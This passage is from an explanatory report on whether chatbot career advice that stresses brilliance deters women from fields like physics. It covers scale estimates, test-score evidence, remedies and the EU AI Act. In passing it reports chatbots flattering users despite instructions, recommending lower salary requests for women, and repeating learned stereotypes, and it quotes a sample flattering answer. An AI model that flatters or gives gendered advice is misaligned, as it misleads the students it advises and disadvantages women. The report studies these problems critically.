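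However, averaging only removes leanings that differ between advisers. If the counsellors grew up with the same stereotypes, and this lowers the share of women entering physics by half a point everywhere, then 2,500 fewer women enter physics, however many counsellors there are. British teenagers recommend different careers to a fictitious classmate depending on the classmate's gender, and the Chilean and Texan trials show that human advisers can influence what students apply for. If a model had learned the same half-point leaning from human writing, replacing the counsellors with it would not change the number of women entering physics.

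The effect of a chatbot's advice depends on how much it emphasizes innate ability compared with the advice it replaces. Chatbot advice that mentioned genius less than the average teacher's would bring more women into physics, even if it still mentioned genius quite often.

Assuming that everyone consults one model is also a simplification, because students use chatbots from several companies, and the same chatbot words its answers differently from one conversation to the next. This variety may make little difference if the models tend to recommend the same things. In one test, 11 models included AI in nearly every list of subjects they recommended studying.

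#### Other sources of advice

Most students also ask other people for advice. Parents are still young people's most common source of careers advice, according to FE Week, a British newspaper about further education. *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports a survey for the price comparison company Uswitch, in which 18% of people in the United Kingdom, and 40% of Gen Z, had made a personal decision based only on a chatbot's advice. The survey covers personal decisions of all kinds, and a company's press release is weak evidence, but it suggests that many young people, though not most, have relied on a chatbot alone.

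A chatbot's advice helps as a second opinion only if it differs from what the student has already heard. If a girl's father and physics teacher have told her that physics is for the gifted, a chatbot that repeats this might have little effect because she already believes it, or it might make the belief look like an established fact.

Chatbots may also change how much people consult each other. In a five-day study of relationship advice with 992 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that getting advice from AI can affect people's stated willingness to seek it from humans. Work Shift raises the related concern that students who rely on chatbots will meet fewer people who could help them. It cites an estimate that half of jobs and internships come through personal connections, which a chatbot can't provide.

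For students who would otherwise get no advice, a chatbot looks like the better option. Before 2020, the Chilean tutoring programme reached only about 6% of students interested in teaching. In the later trial, 35% of students began a conversation with Kai, compared with 28% for human counsellors. IZA's *High school counselors effectively help students choose the right college major* describes research finding that meeting a counsellor improves the choice of field, most of all for students whose parents have little education. If a chatbot provides even part of that benefit, the benefit could outweigh the harm from some of its wording.

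### How many people could it affect?

Small effects can involve many people when a product has a very large number of users, as Nepal and colleagues point out about reflection tools. The calculation is simple:

*change in entrants* = women who consult the model × change in the share who enter the field

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose 500,000 women consult a model about their future. If the model doesn't mention brilliance, 10% of them, or 50,000, enter a certain field. If mentioning brilliance lowers that share to 9.5%, or 47,500, the field loses 2,500 women.

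| Assumed case | Women consulting | Share entering without the message | Share entering with it | Change in entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 500,000 | 10% | 9.5% | −2,500 |
| No effect | 500,000 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Very small effect | 500,000 | 10% | 9.9% | −500 |
| Larger effect | 500,000 | 10% | 9% | −5,000 |
| Half as many users | 250,000 | 10% | 9.5% | −1,250 |
| Less popular field | 500,000 | 1% | 0.95% | −250 |
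| Message encourages women | 500,000 | 10% | 10.2% | +1,000 |

The most important unknown is the effect on each user. Surveys can estimate the number of users reasonably well, and universities publish how many women enter each field. But nobody has measured how much a chatbot's ability framing changes entry, so the last column could be zero, large or even positive.

In the Chilean trials, human tutors who repeatedly contacted students to recruit them into teaching raised enrolment by 0.9 percentage points, from about 10%. The starting example assumes that a chatbot's incidental wording has an effect more than half as large in the opposite direction. That seems high for a single conversation, although a student might use the same chatbot for years.

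The effect needed to produce the same loss looks larger still if few users take in the message. If only one in five of the 500,000 women receives an answer that stresses talent and pays attention to it, the message would have to deter a quarter of the women in that group who would otherwise have entered the field, lowering the group's entry rate from 10% to 7.5%.

But an effect of this size would be very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9.5%, an experiment would need about 55,000 women in each of two groups. Together, the groups would be more than twice the size of the Kai trial, even counting its male students. So a field could be losing thousands of women even if a well-run trial found no significant effect.

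The calculation also counts only women, so it can't show whether the field's gender balance changes, and it leaves out the benefits of advice. If 100,000 of the women would otherwise have had no guidance, and information from the chatbot raised their entry rate by 2.5 percentage points, 2,500 more women would enter, canceling the loss.

### Could the effect feed on itself?

People might write about a field as a place for male geniuses because it has few women. Models trained on that writing would repeat the idea to students, and fewer women would enter the field. Later writing, and the models trained on it, would then reflect an even more male field.

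The evidence for this loop is uneven. Student reviews use "brilliant" and "genius" more often in fields with fewer women, but nobody has shown that a field's makeup comes before the way people write about it. Models learn gendered associations from human text, including subtle ones, but nobody has tested whether they learn which fields supposedly need brilliance and keep repeating it after tuning. For the last step, Kai changed applications by design, but no study has shown that how a chatbot frames ability changes who enters a field.

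Women in the job advert experiments were less interested in mostly male jobs, so a loss of women one year could deter others the next. This is the best-supported part of the loop, and it could happen without a chatbot. The size of the effect depends on how strongly one year influences the next. Suppose a model's wording directly lowers women's share of entrants by one percentage point every year, and each point lost one year lowers the share by another 0.2 points the next. The total loss would gradually approach 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 points. With 0.8 instead of 0.2, it would approach 5 points. Both 0.2 and 0.8 are invented, and no study has estimated the real figure.

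The loop would also be slow, because a field's makeup changes over years or decades. Companies replace their models every few months, so a leaning would have to persist across many generations of models to have much effect through it.

A biased AI assistant could spread a stereotype in writing before the stereotype changes anyone's choice of degree. Students in *Contaminated Collaboration* wrote more stereotyped career plans when they used a biased assistant. If people publish text like that, developers may train later models on it. The paper provides experimental evidence only for the first step, from the model to what people write.

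### Pay, talent and technology

Fields thought to require brilliance are not all well paid, so the effect on a woman's pay of avoiding one depends on what she does instead. She loses income if she gives up on engineering for a lower-paid occupation, but she may earn more if she gives up on philosophy for law. Chatbots' salary advice is tied more directly to pay, since all four models in the largest audit recommended asking for less when the candidate was a woman.

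The clearest estimates of how advice affects the supply of talent again come from Chile. Ajzenman and colleagues estimate that extending the human tutoring programme to all interested students would have reduced the country's projected teacher shortage by 0.8% to 2%. The students it persuaded were disproportionately high achievers. So advice can affect how many capable people enter a profession, but even a deliberate campaign would have reduced the shortage only slightly.

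It is less clear whether talk of brilliance drives away capable people. This matters because a field might lose little if such talk put off only students who would have struggled. The research on students' doubts suggests that it also puts off capable ones, because women's reactions depend partly on stereotypes, which don't measure their own ability. But the experiments did not follow people into a field to see how well they would have done.

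The effects on who builds influential technology are the most speculative. Chatbots often recommend careers in AI, a field whose products affect billions of people. If they also described it as a field for exceptional minds, they might skew it further towards men. But only a tiny fraction of the people who study computing design the most widely used systems, and hiring, funding and working conditions also help determine who they are. A small change in who applies for a degree could fade long before it affected that group, or grow if each later stage also favoured people who seem brilliant.

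## What should an AI adviser say about talent, and who should check?

If physics really does require an exceptional mind, a chatbot that told every student so would be honest, even if that put off more girls than boys. Research on field-specific ability beliefs can't rule out that physics requires one, and Bauer and colleagues take no position on it. Research on how well test scores predict success comes closer to answering the question.

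### What test scores predict

*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) combined results for more than 82,000 graduate students. Scores on the GRE's general mathematics and verbal sections correlated at roughly 0.3 with grades in graduate school, and scores on tests of knowledge in a particular subject correlated at about 0.4. Mathematics scores correlated at only about 0.2 with finishing the degree.

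A correlation of 0.3 is useful to a university choosing among thousands of applicants, but it is much less useful for predicting how one person will do. If scores and grades both follow bell curves, about 40% of students in the lower half on the test will get grades in the upper half. At the extremes, a student in the bottom tenth on the test has about a 29% chance of getting above-average grades, compared with 71% for a student in the top tenth.

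Researchers disagree about how well GRE scores predict who will finish a physics PhD. Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019) studied roughly one in eight American physics PhD students from 2000 to 2010, in *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups but fail to predict doctoral completion*. Among American physics graduates, completion rates differed by less than 10% between those at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the GRE mathematics test. Weissman (2020) objected, in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, that the analysis understated the test's predictive power. Universities tend to admit low scorers only if they have other strengths, so the low scorers in the data are unusually promising.

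*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes children who scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at about age 13. Even within this group, those with higher scores later earned more doctorates and patents. This counts against the idea that, above some threshold, only effort explains why some people achieve more than others.

None of these tests measures an inborn gift, because a score at 13 or 22 also reflects years of teaching and practice. The evidence supports an adviser who says "students with stronger maths marks tend to do better in physics". Both "physics takes a natural gift" and "anyone can become a top physicist if they work hard enough" go beyond the evidence.

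### The case for encouragement and the case for candour

One view is that an adviser should not discourage people on weak grounds, because predictions for individuals are often wrong and mistaken discouragement is hard to notice. A student who gives up on physics because of a chatbot never learns how she would have done, whereas one who was wrongly encouraged will find out when she struggles.

The opposing view is that students deserve to know their odds. A degree takes years and often costs a lot of money, and a student with a 29% chance of above-average grades in one subject might prefer another where her chance is 60%. Withholding that information because she might react badly treats her as someone who can't be trusted with it. Flattery can also backfire, as inflated praise from teachers sometimes does.

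An AI adviser can avoid much of this conflict by sticking to facts it can check. It can't tell whether a student has a gift, but it can look up entry requirements, describe the first-year mathematics and report how many students finish. It can also explain that becoming a leading physicist is much harder than getting a physics degree, and that most physics students don't need to become one.

Some conflict remains, however. A student with poor marks in mathematics who wants to study physics needs to hear that the marks are a problem, even if the adviser says so gently. Accurate odds might also deter some groups more than others, since a student who already doubts her ability may assume that she will be among those who fail. The adviser should still give the odds, because otherwise it would mislead her about a decision that is hers to make. It can reduce the harm by explaining what the odds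 depend on and which of those factors she can change.

### One answer, rewritten

Imagine that a British 17-year-old tells a chatbot that she enjoys physics, expects a B in A-level maths and wonders if she is clever enough for a physics degree. A flattering answer might read:

> Absolutely! Physics rewards people with a natural gift for seeing how the world works, and your curiosity shows you have it. If you trust your talent, you'll do brilliantly.

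A more honest version might read:

> You could be well suited to it, but I'd check the maths first. Many physics degrees ask for an A in maths, so a B would rule out some courses but not all. The first year uses a lot of calculus, and students who arrive with stronger maths tend to find it easier. You can improve by working through problems regularly and asking for help when you're stuck, and some universities offer a foundation year. I can't predict how you'd do from one grade. Which topics are you losing marks on?

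The second answer gives a requirement, two ways to meet it and a limit on what the adviser can predict. It doesn't promise success or describe success as a gift. The closing question also matters, because a student who lost marks on one topic needs different advice from one who is struggling with the whole course.

The honest version is also less cheerful than the flattering one, and might put off more students, at least at first. Nobody has tested how students would respond to it. Researchers would need to compare both versions with an answer that covers only entry requirements, and follow students long enough to see whether they regret their choices.

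### How much can a changed message achieve?

Growth-mindset programmes are the best guide to what changing the message can do, because researchers have tested them on very large numbers of students. The programmes are short and cheap, and they address talent, though not what physics requires. Some trials also measured real choices.

The most important trial is *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* (2019). It tested an online growth mindset program, which took less than an hour, on a nationally representative sample of American secondary school students. Lower-achieving students' grades rose by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale. The share of all students who enrolled in advanced mathematics the following year rose by about 3 percentage points, from roughly a third. The researchers registered their analyses in advance and had other people collect and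 process the data.

The enrolment result is unusual in showing that a message about ability changed which courses teenagers took. But the programme was much more intensive than a remark from a chatbot, since students spent most of an hour on a single idea. Grades improved only where classmates' norms supported the message. A chatbot's encouragement may likewise do little for a girl whose friends and teachers all think physics is for geniuses.

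Macnamara and Burgoyne (2024) are more sceptical of such programmes. Their meta-analysis of 63 studies, with 97,672 participants, found an average effect on achievement of 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.09. At 0.05, about 52% of the students who took part would do better than the average student who didn't. The meta-analysis also found widespread flaws in how researchers had designed and reported the studies. Authors who stood to gain financially from positive results had published larger effects.

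In *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023) replied that a meta-analysis should examine how effects vary rather than focus on a single average, because a programme that helps only struggling students will look weak on average. Several of them had also worked on the national trial. They reanalysed the data and reported positive effects. Macnamara and Burgoyne answered that the reanalysis had changed effect sizes, the coding of subgroups and the choice of studies, often without explanation.

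An average effect near zero can hide a group that benefits, and the difference in effect between girls and boys is what matters for who enters physics. But researchers who can redefine the groups after seeing the data will usually find one that seems to benefit. The national trial is less open to this criticism because it was registered in advance. Results also vary between countries. *Relationships between growth mindsets and math achievement across socioeconomic status* cites replications in Chinese populations that found little or no link between growth mindset and academic outcomes.

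These results suggest that rewording career advice would have a much smaller effect than the job advert experiments imply. The dedication advert raised women's interest by about half a standard deviation, ten times the mindset programmes' average effect on achievement. But the women rated a made-up job minutes after reading about it, while grades depend on months of work.

### Which remedies look promising?

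Rewording the advice itself has the most direct support. Women preferred job adverts that emphasized dedication, and students chose harder assignments after reading teachers' remarks that GPT-4 had rewritten. But if advice credits success entirely to effort, a student who fails may conclude that she was lazy, when she actually had poor teaching or a job that left her little time to study. Describing specific skills and how people learn them avoids this problem and is more useful.

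A developer or school can ask for such wording in the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. This costs almost nothing and can take effect the same day. For example, the instructions could tell the model to name the skills a field uses, explain how people acquire them and avoid guessing at anyone's natural ability. The evidence that models follow such instructions is mixed. In the study of career plans by Hossain and colleagues, one biased instruction roughly doubled the share of the model's recommendations that were stereotypical jobs. But the chatbot that Nepal and colleagues studied often flattered users despite instructions not to. A simple ban on words like "genius" might also lead a model to describe physics as exciting without explaining how people learn it.

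Further training could make a habit more reliable, but only if the people who rate answers know what to look for, because tuning has so far reduced open stereotypes more than implied ones. Showing raters answers about physics and nursing side by side would help them spot differences in framing. No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a model this way.

When Megalokonomou and colleagues told human advisers that people differ in how modestly they describe themselves, the gender gap in recommendations reversed. The researchers argue that diversity training would not have closed the original gap, because the advisers had responded to confidence, not gender. The reversal shows that a short reminder can strongly affect advice but can also easily overcorrect. A modest man would lose out if a chatbot assumed that all men exaggerate. A chatbot could instead ask each student for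 marks and examples of work, but that may not be enough, because seeing workers' actual scores left the gap in the human advisers' recommendations largely unchanged.

Evidence from schools supports showing students women who already work in a field. *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023) studied visits by women scientists to French classrooms. The visits made high-achieving girls in their final year more likely to enrol in selective, male-dominated science programmes. The most effective visits improved students' view of scientific careers without dwelling on the shortage of women. That fits the finding that women are less interested in a job when they read that most of its employees are men.

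A chatbot could apply this by including women in its examples of physicists and describing their daily work. It should still give the true gender ratio to a student who asks. Reading about a physicist is a weaker experience than meeting one, so the French results probably overstate what a chatbot could achieve.

### What developers and careers services do now

In OpenAI's audit of users with different names, fewer than 1% of the name-linked differences in ChatGPT's answers reflected a harmful stereotype. That is reassuring about blatant stereotyping. But a grader comparing two answers at a time can easily miss a gap that appears only as an average over thousands of answers, like the differences in salary advice that Born and colleagues found. The audit would also miss framing that is the same for every user.

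OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models' behaviour that discourage flattery, which would include telling a weak student that she is a born physicist. The rules would do less to stop a model from telling a strong student that physics takes a rare gift, if the model has learned that this is true.

Careers services have concentrated on other risks. The Nuffield Foundation's *Report calls for better evidence on the use of AI* summarizes a review of career guidance in the United Kingdom that the foundation published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society. The reviewers, who consulted 22 organizations, want every young person to have access to a human adviser, with professional support aimed particularly at disadvantaged students. They also advise careers services to ask suppliers for evidence that their products are effective and for details of how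 the models work.

For *Integrating AI and Human Careers Guidance in Higher Education*, Robertson (2026) interviewed eleven careers professionals at British universities. They liked AI for tasks such as drafting CVs and preparing for interviews, but thought empathy and reflective conversation should remain human work. Some described questioning a chatbot together with a student. Robertson recommends that practitioners oversee what AI produces and teach students to evaluate it critically.

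Human oversight helps catch factual errors and generic advice, but it is a weak check on how a chatbot describes ability. A careers adviser who believes physics is for the gifted will see nothing wrong with the same claim from a chatbot. Many students also consult a chatbot because no adviser is available.

Developers are in the best position to check, because they can test how a model describes dozens of fields before they release it and change it if necessary. They also have an interest in favourable results, so outside researchers should be able to repeat the tests. When careers services question suppliers, they could also ask whether the product describes physics and nursing as requiring different kinds of people, and how the supplier knows.

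### Does EU law cover career advice?

Apart from its bans, the European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The uses listed in Annex III of the Act include some in education and employment. The duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

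In education, the list covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education someone can access, or detect cheating in tests. In employment, it covers systems for recruiting and managing workers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these categories to examples, several of which resemble career advice.

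| Use of AI | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommending degrees to a school student from her stated interests | Not high-risk |
| Ranking vacancies for a jobseeker who uses the tool herself | Not high-risk |
| Answering general questions about a university's entry requirements | Not high-risk |
| Advising a college on which course level suits a new student | High-risk |
| Suggesting vacancies to jobseekers through an employment agency | High-risk |
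| Targeting adverts for specific jobs at certain social media users | High-risk |

A student who asks a chatbot what to study therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk categories. The Commission reasons that the student makes the decision herself and the tool only informs her. A chatbot that a school provides for its pupils is harder to classify, because the draft exempts one kind of recommendation tool partly on the grounds that no educational institution uses it.

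This approach fits poorly with how talk about brilliance might do harm. The Commission treats targeted job adverts as high-risk because they affect who hears about a vacancy and who feels encouraged to apply, and a chatbot's career suggestions can affect both. A recruitment tool that decides for itself which qualities a job requires and writes them into the description would also be high-risk, but a chatbot that tells thousands of students that the same occupation requires a brilliant mind would not be, at least on that basis.

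General-purpose chatbots might still come under the high-risk rules in another way. If a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's marketing promoted them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) interprets this as a presumption against broadly marketed products such as ChatGPT, and says companies may find it hard to overcome.

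Even then, the chatbot would be high-risk because an employer could, for instance, use it to screen applicants, not because a student could ask it about physics. The draft guidelines don't make clear whether the company would also have to examine the chatbot's career advice. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting the guidelines.

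The Commission also has to review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add new ones if they meet the Act's conditions. To add career advice, it would have to accept that influencing a student's own choice can be as serious as making a decision about her.
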